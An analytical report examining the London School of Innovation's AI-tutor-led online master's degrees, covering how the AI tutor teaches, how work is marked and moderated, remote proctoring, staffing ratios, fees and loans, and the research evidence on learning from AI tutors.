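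The 81 hours may cover only the activities LSI has timetabled, with students expected to spend the rest reading and revising. This would fit the assessors' remark about independent work. However, they also said the module's time allocations included self-study, alongside tutor-led, AI-led and group learning. Alternatively, the module may have been unfinished, as LSI was still building the AGS and planned to complete it by the end of 2025.

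The figure doesn't prove that the module is too small. Notional hours are an estimate for a typical student, and LSI awards credit for what students achieve and says it measures progress by "demonstrated understanding, not time spent". If students can meet master's-level outcomes in 81 hours, the missing time hardly matters to them, but no students had taken the module, so there were no results to show that they can. LSI could clear this up by publishing the full breakdown of hours for one module, including independent reading.

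### A course tutor or a general chatbot

Unlike a general chatbot, the London School of Innovation's (LSI) AI tutor is connected to a particular course. Khamooshi describes a tutor that works from an approved syllabus, has information about the student and keeps track of what the course has covered and what work is due. LSI also argues that AI tutors explain things at the learner's pace and "do not have 200 other students competing for their attention", but this is true of general chatbots as well.

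This lets the tutor use the same terms and notation as the exam, and avoid relying on a concept from chapter eight while the student is still on chapter three. The tutor also has less need to guess when it can draw on the relevant passage.

But the tutor will repeat any mistake in that passage to every student each time the subject comes up. It may also pick the wrong passage. Master's students ought to ask questions that go beyond the course material. A tutor strictly limited to that material would refuse to answer them, while one with looser limits would answer from the model's general training, and the student might not realise that no academic had approved the answer. LSI says the tutor stays within limits set by academics, but doesn't explain how it handles questions outside them.

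Personalised examples have a similar weakness. An academic can check the original lesson about loans, but the tutor makes up the hospital version during the conversation, so no reviewer will have seen it. Patients differ from borrowers in ways that could make the analogy misleading.

### Asking or telling

LSI's tutor explains the material in a lesson, then questions the student through challenges and Socratic exercises. Questions can expose misunderstandings that reading would not. For example, a student may be able to repeat a definition of overfitting but fail to recognise it in a set of results.

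Asking questions works badly when the student lacks the knowledge to answer them. The student may then just guess from one hint to the next, or be tired and want the explanation. Questions can also give away too much, so that the student reaches the answer without understanding why it is right. The tutor may also misjudge a reply, for example by rejecting a correct answer because the wording is unfamiliar.

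A sensible rule is to let students ask for a direct explanation after they have made a real attempt, then give them a new problem to check that they understood the explanation. LSI's challenge-then-answer sequence could work this way. Students can paste the tutor's questions into another chatbot and copy back the replies, and the knowledge graph then records progress they have not made.

### Fixed or adaptive order

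A conventional course takes all students through the topics in the same order and at the same speed. This bores some and confuses others, but they arrive at a seminar having studied the same material. An adaptive course lets students skip topics they know and return to any they haven't learned. LSI combines ten chapters with an adaptive route through the concepts.

An adaptive route depends on the quality of LSI's knowledge graph. If the graph leaves out a link between two concepts, the tutor may introduce the second before the student is ready. The tutor also has to estimate what each student knows from a small number of answers, so it can move on too soon after a lucky guess or send a competent student back over familiar material after a careless slip.

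Module leaders can improve the map by looking for concepts that many students fail right after the tutor marks the previous one as mastered. That pattern suggests a missing link or a quiz that is too easy. Students should also be able to override the tutor and open any chapter they want. The assessors saw that students could move around the material in different views, which suggests LSI allows this.

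### When the tutor is wrong

Khamooshi accepts that AI tutors can be "confidently incorrect". This is a particular problem in teaching because students are still learning the subject and can't easily spot mistakes.

How often it happens depends partly on the underlying model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't get right. The firm has found large differences between leading models.

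The guessing rate covers only questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so it differs from the overall error rate. Suppose a student asks 200 questions during a module and ten of them fall into this group. If the model guesses 60 per cent of the time, it will present about six wrong answers as correct. If it guesses 4 per cent of the time, it will probably present none. A tutor with good course material should face fewer questions it can't answer, so LSI's tutor could do better than its underlying model would alone.

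LSI doesn't name the model behind its tutor in Khamooshi's essay or on its pages about the technology, and neither does the OfS's assessment. LSI calls the technology proprietary, but this could refer to its own software running on another company's model. The school told the assessors that it planned to add the latest AI technologies to its platform, so the model may change while a student is on the course.

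Leading models differ so much that applicants have good reason to ask which one LSI uses and how it tests a replacement. A college building its own tutor should test each candidate model on its own syllabus, including questions that the course material doesn't answer. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

Khamooshi lists three safeguards. The AI tutor gives feedback only on work that doesn't count towards the degree, students can ask an academic to review that feedback, and LSI audits what the tutor tells them. The first safeguard stops the tutor's errors from directly affecting marks, but a student who learns something wrong from the tutor may still repeat it in the exam and lose marks. Asking for a review helps only if the student suspects a mistake.

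The audit could catch errors that students miss, which makes it the most important of the three. Khamooshi doesn't say how many conversations LSI checks, who reads them or what LSI has found. Because the AGS records students' academic activity, LSI may be able to look up a disputed conversation and find other students who received the same explanation.

The Office for Students noted that LSI seemed to depend on AI to support distance learners, called the approach "non-standard" and warned that relying on it too heavily could bring extra risk. The assessors wrote that LSI should amend its New DAPs plan to deal with that risk, but they left this out of their formal list of changes. For the same criterion, they asked only for more milestones from LSI's monitoring rules.

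## How students' work is marked

LSI's AI gives feedback on formative work, which doesn't count towards the degree, and academics mark summative work, which does. Kathrani described the same split to Times Higher Education. The standard of an LSI degree therefore depends on a fairly conventional marking system run by a small staff.

### Weekly feedback from the AI

Every week, students complete interactive quizzes and a short Socratic reflection. The Office for Students says the feedback is almost instant, and its assessors thought these exercises would give students "clear developmental opportunities". Students also review case studies, take part in forum activities and discuss their progress with staff. LSI's *Assessment Regulations* list staff and other students as sources of feedback alongside AI tools.

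Quizzes are easier for the AI to handle than reflections, which have no fixed answer. An academic can check a fixed quiz answer once, and the software then only has to explain it. In a reflection, a student might write that a lender's model failed because it had too little data, which could be partly right. The AI then has to decide whether to accept this, correct it or ask another question.

The assessors saw examples of the AI's feedback, but their report describes no comparison with an academic's feedback on the same work. A college that copies the model should make that comparison before it relies on the AI. Two academics and the AI could each grade and comment on the same 100 reflections independently. Human markers also disagree, so the fair test is whether the AI agrees with the academics about as often as the academics agree with each other.

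The college should look at more than correlation, which measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. Suppose an academic gives three answers 48, 58 and 68, and the AI gives them 58, 68 and 78. The correlation is perfect, but every AI mark is ten too high. If the pass mark is 50, a student who should have failed passes. Someone also has to read the AI's comments, because it can give the right grade for the wrong reason.

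Generous feedback can mislead students even on work that doesn't count towards their marks, because a student who does well in the AI's exercises throughout a module will reasonably expect to pass the exam. Module leaders can check for this problem by comparing each class's formative results with its exam marks. Much higher formative results would suggest that the exercises are too easy or the feedback too generous.

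### Setting the assignment

In the assessors' example of a 15-credit module, the essay and the invigilated exam each count for half the mark, so a student who scored 64 on the essay and 56 on the exam would get 60 for the module.

The module leader drafts the essay brief with the teaching team. The draft includes guidance for the markers, such as a model answer, and marking criteria specific to that essay, which describe what a student has to show for each grade.

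A panel of LSI academics then checks that the essay tests the right outcomes at the right level and covers what the module taught. The module leader revises the brief and sends it to the external examiner, whose comments are especially useful at this stage because careful marking can't make up for a bad question. The director of education then gives final approval. The AGS keeps a record of the comments and revisions.

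Each assignment has to match the module's learning outcomes, LSI's general criteria for master's-level work and criteria specific to that assignment. The assessors saw a risk that these could gradually "drift apart". For example, an outcome might require students to build a machine learning model, while the specific criteria reward a well-written description of one. Students could then earn the credit without showing that they can build one. The assessors had seen sample briefs but no live assignments, so they asked LSI to report on its briefs in its first quarterly update during probation.

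### Submission and marking

Students submit the essay under an ID number instead of their name and declare that the work is their own. Everyone taking the assignment gets the brief at the same time and has the same deadline, apart from students with approved adjustments or extenuating circumstances. Students on the flexible online route who finish the material early may therefore have to wait for the next deadline or exam period.

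The markers usually come from LSI's Teaching and Assessment Team. They may never have taught the students, which can also happen on courses that are not led by AI. For example, the University of Westminster's *Academic Regulations 2026/27, Section 12* allows someone who has not taught a module to mark it.

The module leader meets the markers beforehand so that they apply the criteria consistently. LSI's *Marking, Grading, and External Scrutiny Regulations* tell markers to use their academic judgement, the full range of marks from 0 to 100, and only the materials the module leader provides. The regulations don't mention AI. The limit on materials seems to prevent markers from using a chatbot to grade essays, but an explicit rule would be clearer, especially at a school whose staff use AI to help write lessons.

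Markers use a rubric, a grid that describes work at each level, and select the descriptions that fit the essay. They add written or audio comments on what went well and what the student could improve. Students should receive this feedback within 20 working days (about four weeks) of the deadline, a limit LSI aims to meet 95 per cent of the time. Semesters last only four months, so if an essay is due late in the module, students could sit the exam before they get their feedback.

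### Checking the marks of a class of 30

After the first marking, a second LSI marker moderates a quarter of the essays, or about eight in a class of 30, to check that the marks and comments are fair and consistent. If the moderator disagrees with the marks, a second moderator looks at them. If the disagreement continues, a different marker marks the work again. For the final project, two academics independently mark every student's work.

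The external examiner then receives a 25 per cent sample, again eight essays, along with the whole class's marks and details of the internal moderation. The Office for Students noted that this flat percentage was not typical. Other UK institutions usually set a minimum sample size and make sure the sample represents the full range of grades. The assessors still thought 25 per cent was suitable for the student numbers LSI planned and would make the moderation "statistically viable". They said LSI might need to review the percentage as the school grows.

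LSI's published regulations are more detailed than the assessors' description. They require the external examiner's sample to include work from all grades, every fail and every borderline case (within two marks of a grade boundary). This addresses the concern about the range of grades, but the numbers are inconsistent.

If LSI uses the usual master's boundaries of 50, 60 and 70, any mark from 48 to 52, 58 to 62 or 68 to 72 is borderline. In a class of 30 with marks spread evenly between 45 and 75, about 17 essays would then be fails or borderline, more than twice the eight in a 25 per cent sample. The rule makes sense only if 25 per cent is a minimum. LSI should state this, or module leaders will have to choose which borderline students to leave out.

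A flat percentage also works badly for very small classes, which LSI may well have at first. A quarter of a class of six is only two essays, too few to show much about the marking. For a class of 200, the sample would be 50 essays, probably more than the examiner needs. A minimum number of essays, with a lower percentage for large classes, would solve both problems.

Even a good sample can miss individual mistakes. If one of the 30 essays has a badly wrong mark, a random sample of eight has a 27 per cent chance of including it. If three do, the chance of including at least one is about 62 per cent. Sampling is better at revealing a pattern, such as one marker being too harsh. Because the moderator and the external examiner concentrate on fails and borderline cases, an essay with a comfortable mark of 65 may have only one reader.

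LSI also aims for a "discrepancy rate" of less than 5 per cent between initial and moderated marks, but its marking regulations don't define the rate. If moderators sample eight essays from a class of 30 and change one mark, the rate is 12.5 per cent of the sample, which misses the target, or 3.3 per cent of the class, which meets it. The target could also discourage moderators from disagreeing with the initial marks, and LSI would learn more by recording why marks changed.

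### If the external examiner disagrees

LSI's *External Examiner Regulations* exclude current employees and governors, anyone who worked or studied at the school in the past five years, and people with close ties to the programme's staff or students. Examiners normally serve for four years. They judge whether the marking meets the right standard, but don't settle disputes between LSI's own markers.

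If an examiner thinks a module's marks are too generous and can't settle the disagreement informally with the module leader, the director of education decides. The examiner can also raise the problem in a separate report on standards, which goes directly to the chair of the Academic Board. But when the assessors examined LSI, the director of education was also the chair, so an examiner who was overruled would have had to send that report to the person who overruled them.

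The same problem affects the statement that external examiners have to sign at the end of each examination board meeting, confirming that the board followed its procedures. An examiner who refuses to sign has to explain why to the chair of the Academic Board. LSI's whistleblowing policy lets examiners go to a member of the Board of Governors instead, but it would be simpler to send every report on standards to an independent governor as well, so that examiners don't have to use the whistleblowing policy to reach one.

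Marks are provisional until the Module Examination Board confirms them, with at least one external examiner present. The Programme Examination Board uses the confirmed marks to decide each student's degree and classification. Students who pass a module can't retake it for a higher mark.

### Students' use of AI in coursework

LSI doesn't ban students from using AI. Khamooshi told Future Campus that the school wants AI to be part of assessment "rather than treated mainly as contraband". Khamooshi argues that graduates will use AI at work, so assessment should test whether students know their subject well enough to question the AI's output, improve it and take responsibility for the result.

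An assignment of this kind might give students an AI-written report recommending a model for approving loans. They would find the report's flaws, test the model on new data and decide whether the lender should use it. This would be closer to a manager's work than writing an essay on the history of machine learning, and students would need to defend their decision as well as describe the technology.

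Changing the question makes coursework more relevant. But AI can also criticise a report and suggest improvements, so a good answer to this assignment would not show that the judgement in it was the student's own.

LSI tries to prevent misuse of generative AI mainly through teaching. Its Digital Acumen module covers acceptable and unacceptable uses, and students get further guidance during induction. The assessors thought this would be enough to prevent misconduct, but they had no students to observe. Clear rules are also more likely to help students who are confused than to stop those who intend to cheat.

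The assessors do not describe any AI-detection software for coursework. Such software estimates whether AI produced a piece of text, but even a correct result would not prove misconduct at LSI, because the assignment may have allowed the student to use AI in that way. Anonymous marking also makes misconduct harder to detect, because markers can't compare an essay with the same student's earlier work.

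A short conversation about the essay would be better evidence. The marker could ask why the student chose one method over another, or what would change if the data were different. At 15 minutes per student, a class of 30 would take seven and a half hours. LSI's regulations already provide for live assessments, and the final project includes a presentation. Speaking to every student would also be fairer than questioning only those whose writing looks suspicious.

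With the 50-50 split, a high essay mark can make up for a low exam mark. A student with 70 for the essay and 35 for the exam would average 52.5. If the exam is the main check that students can do the work themselves, a college should require a pass in the exam as well as a passing average.

### Remote proctoring

LSI uses an outside platform to run its exams and monitor students while they take them. Its regulations require an identity check. The Office for Students assessors asked LSI about misconduct and discussed with it a hypothetical student who used AI during an exam. They reported that the monitoring tools could detect students opening and using generative AI, and considered these methods likely to be effective.

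This is much weaker evidence than a trial. LSI had not yet held an exam, and the assessment report gives no figures for how often the tools catch AI use or wrongly flag honest students. A college choosing a proctoring service should ask for both figures, preferably from an independent test.

Even a small rate of false alarms can matter when most students are honest. LSI expects to have 350 students by the third year. If each takes four exams, there will be 1,400 in all. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose students use AI improperly in 3 per cent of these exams, and the software detects 80 per cent of those cases but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest exams.

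| | Exams | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Improper AI use | 42 | About 34 |
| No improper AI use | 1,358 | About 27 |
| Total | 1,400 | About 61 |

In this example, about 44 per cent of the flags would fall on honest students, so LSI can't treat a flag as proof. Eight cases of improper use would also go unnoticed.

The school's misconduct process allows for human judgement. The module leader investigates a suspected case and can refer the student to an Academic Practice Review, which may end in guidance or a warning. If there is evidence of misconduct, the case can go to an Academic Misconduct Panel. The panel should see the evidence behind a flag, such as the relevant part of a recording, and hear the student's explanation, because a risk score alone would give the student nothing specific to answer.

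### Decisions that should stay human

Kathrani (2026), in *The student journey and AI*, argues that automation is riskiest when it affects people's "life chances or identity". Kathrani lists admissions, disability support, suspected misconduct, decisions about whether students can progress or must leave, and "employability signalling". The last term isn't defined, but it could include software that rates students' job prospects.

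The table compares this list with LSI's rules, mostly as the assessors describe them.

| Decision | What LSI's rules provide | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Staff apply set entry criteria; the Executive Committee or its delegates consider disclosed convictions | Whether software screens or ranks applicants |
| Disability support | Students can request adjustments, including other exam formats and later deadlines | Whether extra exam time depends on individual need |
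| Suspected misconduct | The module leader investigates and a panel can hear the case | How much weight a proctoring flag carries |
| Progression and leaving | Examination boards decide, with external examiners among their members | How much automated warnings influence staff beforehand |
| Employability | Students get careers events, CV workshops and career development tools | Whether any tool rates their prospects |

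LSI's rules mostly agree with Kathrani's list, since people make the formal decisions. The clearest conflict, over disability, comes from a fixed rule rather than AI. Under the policy the assessors saw, every student who needed an exam adjustment got 20 per cent extra time, though some might need more time, rest breaks or a different format. The assessors said this approach reflected equality rather than equity, and recommended that LSI review it.

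Kathrani likewise lists complex disability adjustments among the cases that don't fit simple rules and need a person's attention. LSI's published assessment regulations mention extra exam time without giving a percentage, so the school may have dropped the fixed figure. Disabled applicants may want to ask how much extra time they would get, because the assessors found that every module had a compulsory exam.

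Admissions may be hard for outsiders to check. The assessors thought LSI's entry criteria were fair, but LSI hadn't specified in its New DAPs plan what evidence would show that staff were following them. The assessors asked LSI to add this to the plan.

The software can influence whether a student progresses long before an examination board meets. It alerts staff when a student's engagement falls and recommends when to intervene. A personal tutor might then suggest that the student take a break from the course. Kathrani warns that a recommendation in effect becomes a decision when people act on it at scale. Tutors should therefore record their own reasons for such advice, including what the student told them, so that LSI can later explain it without relying on a dashboard alert.

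## Staff numbers, human contact and fees

LSI's president, Paymon Khamooshi, claims that a working professional at LSI gets "more individualised academic contact" than on a comparable part-time master's elsewhere. This is possible, because academics who don't lecture have more time for individual students. But the clearest figure for such contact in LSI's policies is 45 minutes a year with a personal tutor, and its staffing plan doesn't show how much other contact students will get.

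### Where the extra time would come from

Khamooshi argues that universities adopted lectures when expertise was scarce, and taught everyone at the same pace because individual tuition was impractical for large numbers. An AI tutor can now explain a concept as often as a student needs. Students no longer pay for "scheduled delivery to a room of fifty", and academics can spend more time on seminars, supervision, pastoral care, course design and marking.

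Suppose, as a rough example, that a module leader gives 20 hours of lectures and spends another 20 preparing them. Without the lectures, the leader would have 40 more hours for students. That is two hours per student in a class of 20, 48 minutes in a class of 50 and 12 minutes in a class of 200. A lecture takes the same time to give however many people attend, so dropping it frees more time per student in small classes.

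LSI also has uses for academics' time other than contact with students. Kathrani, the director of education, told Times Higher Education that the model would let academics concentrate more on research. They also have to check AI-generated lessons.

### The support LSI promises

Kathrani describes three kinds of human support alongside the AI tutor: module leaders, personal tutors and a student success team. Module leaders oversee the content and answer students' questions about it. Personal tutors give general academic guidance, help students make sense of feedback and discuss their career plans. The student success team helps with stress, loneliness, accommodation and other wellbeing problems.

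The London School of Innovation's *Personal Academic Tutoring (PAT) Policy* gives full-time students at least three formal meetings a year with a personal tutor, the first within three weeks of enrolling. Only one has to be individual. Part-time students get proportionately fewer meetings. Each tutor can have up to 50 students and gets 90 minutes a year for each, half for contact and half for related work.

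A tutor with 50 students therefore has 37.5 hours a year for meetings. If the tutor splits the students into groups of ten and holds two one-hour sessions with each group, that takes ten hours and leaves 33 minutes for an individual meeting with each student. This amount of contact is reasonable as pastoral support, but it is a tiny part of the degree's 1,800 hours of expected study.

Students can ask for extra meetings. Khamooshi's account of a typical week includes a one-to-one with the personal tutor about a dissertation idea. But a student who had a half-hour meeting like that every week would use up the year's 45 minutes in the second week, and LSI would have to find the extra time elsewhere in the tutor's workload.

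Most individual contact would therefore have to come from module leaders and project supervisors. The London School of Innovation promises one-to-one sessions "with every student" and one-to-one supervision for the final project. Studyportals' course listing, *MSc AI and Machine Learning (Online)*, lists the project as 60 of the 180 credits, so supervision could involve a lot of contact. LSI doesn't specify how long these sessions last or how many each student gets.

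The London School of Innovation's *Teaching and Learning Policy* also lists an introductory lecture, nine weekly workshops, live lectures and seminars in which students present their research. LSI's accounts differ on how much live teaching online students will get. Workshops and seminars are group teaching, so they wouldn't support a claim about individual time even if online students got all of the live teaching listed.

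Testing that claim requires comparing how much time each student spends alone with an academic at LSI and on a comparable course. Khamooshi gives neither figure.

### The staffing plan

When the assessors examined LSI in 2025, it had a director of education and five adjuncts. The founders might also do some teaching. According to the Office for Students, LSI planned to have 15 staff in its first year of teaching, 32 in the second and 43 in the third, when it expected to have 350 students. These totals include staff in student services, operations and technology.

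LSI planned to rely mainly on adjuncts at first and on full-time academics later. It expected to recruit full-time module leaders by June 2027, a year after the first master's students were due. A full-time student who started in June 2026 could therefore finish the taught modules without having a full-time module leader. Applicants may want to ask how many hours a week their module leaders work for LSI, because an adjunct with another job may have little time for the one-to-one sessions that LSI promises.

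The assessors were inconsistent about which staff LSI had already recruited. They wrote in one place that it had recruited its programme leaders, who are each responsible for a whole degree, and in another that it would recruit them during the first year. They also wrote that recruitment for the student success team was about to start, but reported elsewhere that LSI had filled a post on it.

### What 18 to 1 means

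LSI planned to have one academic for every 18 students. It chose this ratio after looking at London institutions with similar courses, and the assessors thought it appropriate. Their report doesn't name those institutions or give their ratios.

At 18 students per academic, LSI would need about 19 academics to teach 350 students. That is fewer than half of a staff of 43, and would leave about 24 people in student services, operations and technology.

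This calculation counts part-time and full-time students the same. Universities often count full-time equivalents instead, where two half-time students count as one. If all 350 students took the course part-time over two years, they would be 175 full-time equivalents, and LSI would need only about ten academics. Each academic would have about 35 students to get to know. The choice of method could matter a lot at LSI, which aims its courses at people with jobs, but the assessors don't mention which one LSI used.

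If conventional colleges in London also have about 18 students per academic, that supports part of Khamooshi's argument, because LSI would have as many academics per student and its academics would spend less time lecturing. But the ratio doesn't measure how much time academics spend with students. If an academic works 1,600 hours a year and has 18 students, spending 5 per cent of that time on individual meetings gives each student about four and a half hours a year, while spending 25 per cent gives each about 22 hours.

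### Whether the staff know the subjects

The assessors based their finding of "some, but limited" subject expertise largely on the CVs of the five adjuncts, who had a mix of industry and academic experience. The OfS redacted parts of the passage on these CVs, so outsiders can't tell which subjects were weakest.

LSI's job descriptions for full-time academics ask for expertise in four out of ten areas, ranging from AI and data science to project management. The assessors said these descriptions set out the expertise needed for four of the six planned master's degrees, but didn't mention the other two, AI and Machine Learning and Software Technical Leadership. Both are technical courses, so applicants to either should ask who will teach the specialist modules.

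Professors and associate professors need a doctorate in a relevant subject, but assistant professors need only a master's. Some students could therefore have a teacher qualified only to the level they are studying for. That may not matter if the teacher has spent years building software, but it could be a weakness in a research project supervisor.

The assessors had reason to worry that the recruitment plans might be "overly ambitious", since an AI engineer may never have taught and an experienced lecturer may not want to stop lecturing. LSI plans to give staff 40 hours a year for professional development, along with mentoring and money for conferences. The assessors still saw no evidence that LSI couldn't carry out its plans.

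### The fee

A master's degree at LSI costs £11,900 in 2026/27, according to the school's *Master's Loan (Student Finance England)*. In October 2026, the course page for the MSc Digital Innovation and Entrepreneurship quoted £496 a month, or £11,904 over the 24 months of the part-time course. Studyportals listed £11,900 as a yearly fee in November 2026, which could mislead part-time students into expecting to pay it twice.

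In April, LSI's *Funding Your Master's Studies* gave the fee for 2026/27 as £9,900, the same month that Khamooshi gave it as £11,900. In August, LSI was still instructing chatbots to quote £9,900 unless a course page had a different figure, so a student who asks a chatbot may get a price that is £2,000 too low.

The fee covers the AI tutor, online materials, supervision and assessment, but not a computer, internet access or outside certifications. Under the London School of Innovation's *Tuition Fees, Additional Charges, and Deposits Policy and Schedule*, fees generally rise every August by 5 per cent or inflation, whichever is higher. A 5 per cent rise would take the fee to £12,495 in 2027/28. Part-time students may want to ask whether they would pay the increase in their second year. Retaking a 15-credit module costs about £990.

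Khamooshi says scholarships can bring the cost down to £4,950. Studyportals describes three: £3,000 for students from lower-income households, £4,000 for high-achieving women and £6,000 for exceptional applicants who want to use technology for social good. None of these alone would reduce the £11,900 fee to £4,950. The £4,950 figure is half of £9,900, so it may date from when the fee was lower.

LSI charges home and international students the same fees. In *International Student Fees*, it attributes this to an AI-driven platform that reduces its overheads. Many universities charge international students much more. At the University of Lincoln, for example, one master's course cost £10,500 for home students and £18,400 for international students in 2025/26. The university's *Course Fees* listed £9,400 and £17,100 for another.

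On these figures, LSI is cheaper for international students but not for home students. Lincoln's prices are for conventional courses, though, so another university's online master's would be a fairer comparison. Applicants may also want to compare the hours of live teaching.

### The Master's Loan

Eligible students can borrow up to £12,858 from the government through the Master's Loan. That covers the current fee and leaves £958. The London School of Innovation lists these main conditions:

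- The student normally lives in England and has lived in the UK for the past three years.
- The student is under 60 on the first day of the first academic year.
- The student doesn't already have a master's degree or a higher one, and has never had a Master's Loan.
- The course is a full 180-credit master's.

The rule on earlier degrees will exclude some of the mid-career professionals LSI wants to attract. Student Finance England decides who is eligible without considering income or savings. It pays the loan directly to the student in three instalments a year, and part-time students get half the total in each of their two years.

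LSI requires students to pay the whole fee or the first instalment before they register. For a full-time student paying by semester, the first instalment is about £3,970, so applicants should check whether the loan will arrive in time. Two annual rises of 5 per cent would take the fee to about £13,120 in 2028/29, more than the current maximum loan.

### What the fees would pay for

Individual contact is expensive because it takes up academics' time. The table shows what 350 students would bring in at current prices, in total and for each of the 43 planned staff. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

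| | Fees per year | Per member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| All full-time, paying £11,900 | £4.17 million | About £97,000 |
| All part-time, paying £11,900 over two years | £2.08 million | About £48,000 |
| All full-time, paying £4,950 | £1.73 million | About £40,000 |

The money also has to cover AI, software, premises and external examiners. If most students are part-time or have large scholarships, fees alone may not pay for 43 full-time staff. LSI could employ more people part-time, recruit more slowly or use more of the founders' money. The first two options would leave less time for the individual contact that Khamooshi promises.

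### The argument about academics' jobs

Times Higher Education noted in its report on LSI that many UK academics fear losing their jobs because universities are short of money. Kathrani told the magazine that AI was "a question of partnership" rather than replacement, and suggested that it could ease academics' workloads.

If AI takes over half of lecturers' work, a university can give them more time with students or employ half as many. A university with a large deficit has a strong reason to employ fewer.

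LSI's best answer is that it has no lecturers to replace and intends to create teaching jobs, at a ratio based on other London institutions. Khamooshi adds that more is expected of academics under the model, not less. A sceptic could reply that a new college backed by its founders' money is a poor guide to what a struggling university would do with the same software. LSI's first teaching posts are also for contractors, although it plans to move to mainly full-time staff.

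Administrative jobs may be at greater risk, because LSI also uses AI agents for admissions, student support and compliance. Even so, the plan seems to include about 24 non-academic staff for 350 students, or one for every 15.

Khamooshi has AI explain the material and academics make the judgements. This division may make it harder for academics to notice what students find difficult, which they often discover by trying to explain the material. A lecturer who hears the same question three times can try a different explanation the following week, but someone who only marks the essays finds out too late to help.

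LSI can answer that its software shows staff which concepts each student is struggling with, in more detail than a lecturer could get from a room of fifty, and that academics still have plenty of chances to explain things in seminars and one-to-one sessions. This is a good answer if those sessions happen often. If they don't, new academics will get little practice at explaining difficult ideas, a skill LSI's staff need in order to judge the AI tutor's explanations.

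## Whether students learn from an AI tutor

University students who study with an AI tutor usually do somewhat better on later tests taken without it. But most of the trials behind that finding lasted an hour or a week, and the longest ran for a few months. LSI's tutor does most of the teaching for a year or more, often for people who study alone after work, so the trials only partly support the school's approach.

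### What a fair test needs

LSI's first graduates could do well in their exams for reasons other than the tutor's teaching. People who apply for an AI-taught master's may be unusually motivated, and some will already know part of the subject from their jobs. To separate the effect of the teaching from the students' ability, researchers randomly assign people or whole classes to different teaching methods, so that the groups are otherwise similar.

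Researchers testing an AI tutor also have to choose what to compare it with. Almost any teaching works better than none, but it is much harder to do better than a good seminar. A college that wants to drop its lectures needs to know how the tutor compares with lectures.

Students have to take the final test without the AI, or it will measure how well the student and the AI do together. Testing them again some weeks later is better still, because people forget much of what they can repeat at the end of a lesson.

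The OfS's assessors had no results of this kind for LSI's degrees because the school had no degree students in 2025. The short courses LSI has sold since 2024 could have provided such results. The anonymous testimonials on its home page don't show whether students learned, because a student can enjoy using a tutor without learning much from it. Applicants should ask whether LSI has tested its short-course students before and after their courses, and whether they took the second test without the tutor.

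### What an effect size means

Researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely marks are spread. Suppose the marks for a module average 60 with an SD of 10, so about two-thirds of students score between 50 and 70. An effect of 0.3 SD would add three marks to the average. In a class of 30 with a pass mark of 50, about three students would fail instead of five.

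That is a large effect for education. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomised trials with a median effect of 0.10 SD. It also cites an average effect of 0.29 SD for structured human tutoring programmes.

The same figure can mean more or less depending on the test. A five-question quiz at the end of a lesson covers only what the tutor has just taught, while a module exam also covers material from weeks ago and requires students to work out which parts of it they need. A tutor could easily raise quiz scores without raising exam scores.

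Small colleges will struggle to measure effects of this size. A simple trial needs about 350 students, split evenly into two groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 SD. LSI expects to have 350 students in its third year.

### AI added to university courses

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI in courses much like LSI's. The trial covered 55 classes, 25 of them graduate-level, in applied science and technology subjects including machine learning, data analytics and forecasting. About 7,200 students took part between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

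Each lecturer designed AI tools for their own class. Some built coaches that asked Socratic questions, some built tutors for exam practice, and some built simulated people for students to interview. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term. They compared each class's results with the same lecturer's results from earlier terms.

Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (SD) in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages. Students took the exams in person, supervised by staff or monitoring software, so they had little chance of using AI. The estimates are imprecise, and in the student-level analysis the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 SD.

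The researchers excluded ten sets of class results from this analysis because the exams had not reliably prevented students from using AI. This was sensible, but it wasn't in their original plan, so the result is a little less certain.

Course evaluations did not improve. But in a separate survey, 16 times as many students thought the AI had improved the course as thought it had made the course worse. Fewer than half of the students answered that survey, and those who liked the tools may have been more likely to reply.

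The lecturers in this trial kept teaching, so the gain came from AI and a lecturer together. The trial did not test what would happen if a college took the lectures away.

Li and colleagues think the tools worked because lecturers designed them for students they knew. They contrast this with studies in which everyone had to use the same tool, including a 2026 university trial by Jing Liu and others that they count among the negative results. If they are right, this counts against LSI's approach, since every module there runs on one in-house platform. But no class in their trial used a standard tool for comparison, so the explanation is a plausible guess. The lecturers had also taught their courses at least once before, which nobody at LSI will have done in the first year.

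Six of the 25 lecturers who used AI noticed changes in how students sought human help, and one reported fewer emails and visits to office hours. LSI promises human contact, and its students can ask for one-to-one sessions with their module leader, but they may not bother if the AI tutor has already given them an answer. The module leader would then lose a good chance to check whether the answer was right.

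### An AI lesson instead of a class

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, tested something closer to LSI's model. In autumn 2023, 194 undergraduates on Kestin's course each had one lesson in class and one with an AI tutor at home. Half had the AI lesson in the first week and half in the second.

The class was a demanding comparison. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin's students work through problems together, get feedback and hear short explanations after they have tried for themselves, instead of listening to traditional lectures. The AI lesson used the same activities. Kestin gave the tutor the correct solutions and told it to keep its replies short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first.

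Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported that students scored 4.4 on average after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. It also described the gains from the AI lesson as about double those from the class, which fits the scores if students started on about 2.8 and so gained 1.6 points from the AI and 0.8 from the class. These results were preliminary, and the full paper came out in 2025. In a later conference abstract, Miller and Kestin described learning gains "approaching a standard deviation", which would be a very large effect.

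However, the effect was on a short test taken straight after a single lesson. The students were at Harvard and already enrolled on a well-taught course. They took the AI lesson at a fixed time, with someone supervising over Zoom. An LSI student who opens the tutor at nine in the evening has no one watching and can easily stop.

In an interview that KQED published, the physicist Kestin said the tutor would be best used to introduce a topic before class, so that students with weaker backgrounds could take a fuller part in the discussion. Kestin doesn't want it to replace classes. This argument for flipped learning supports LSI's model only if students also get the discussion.

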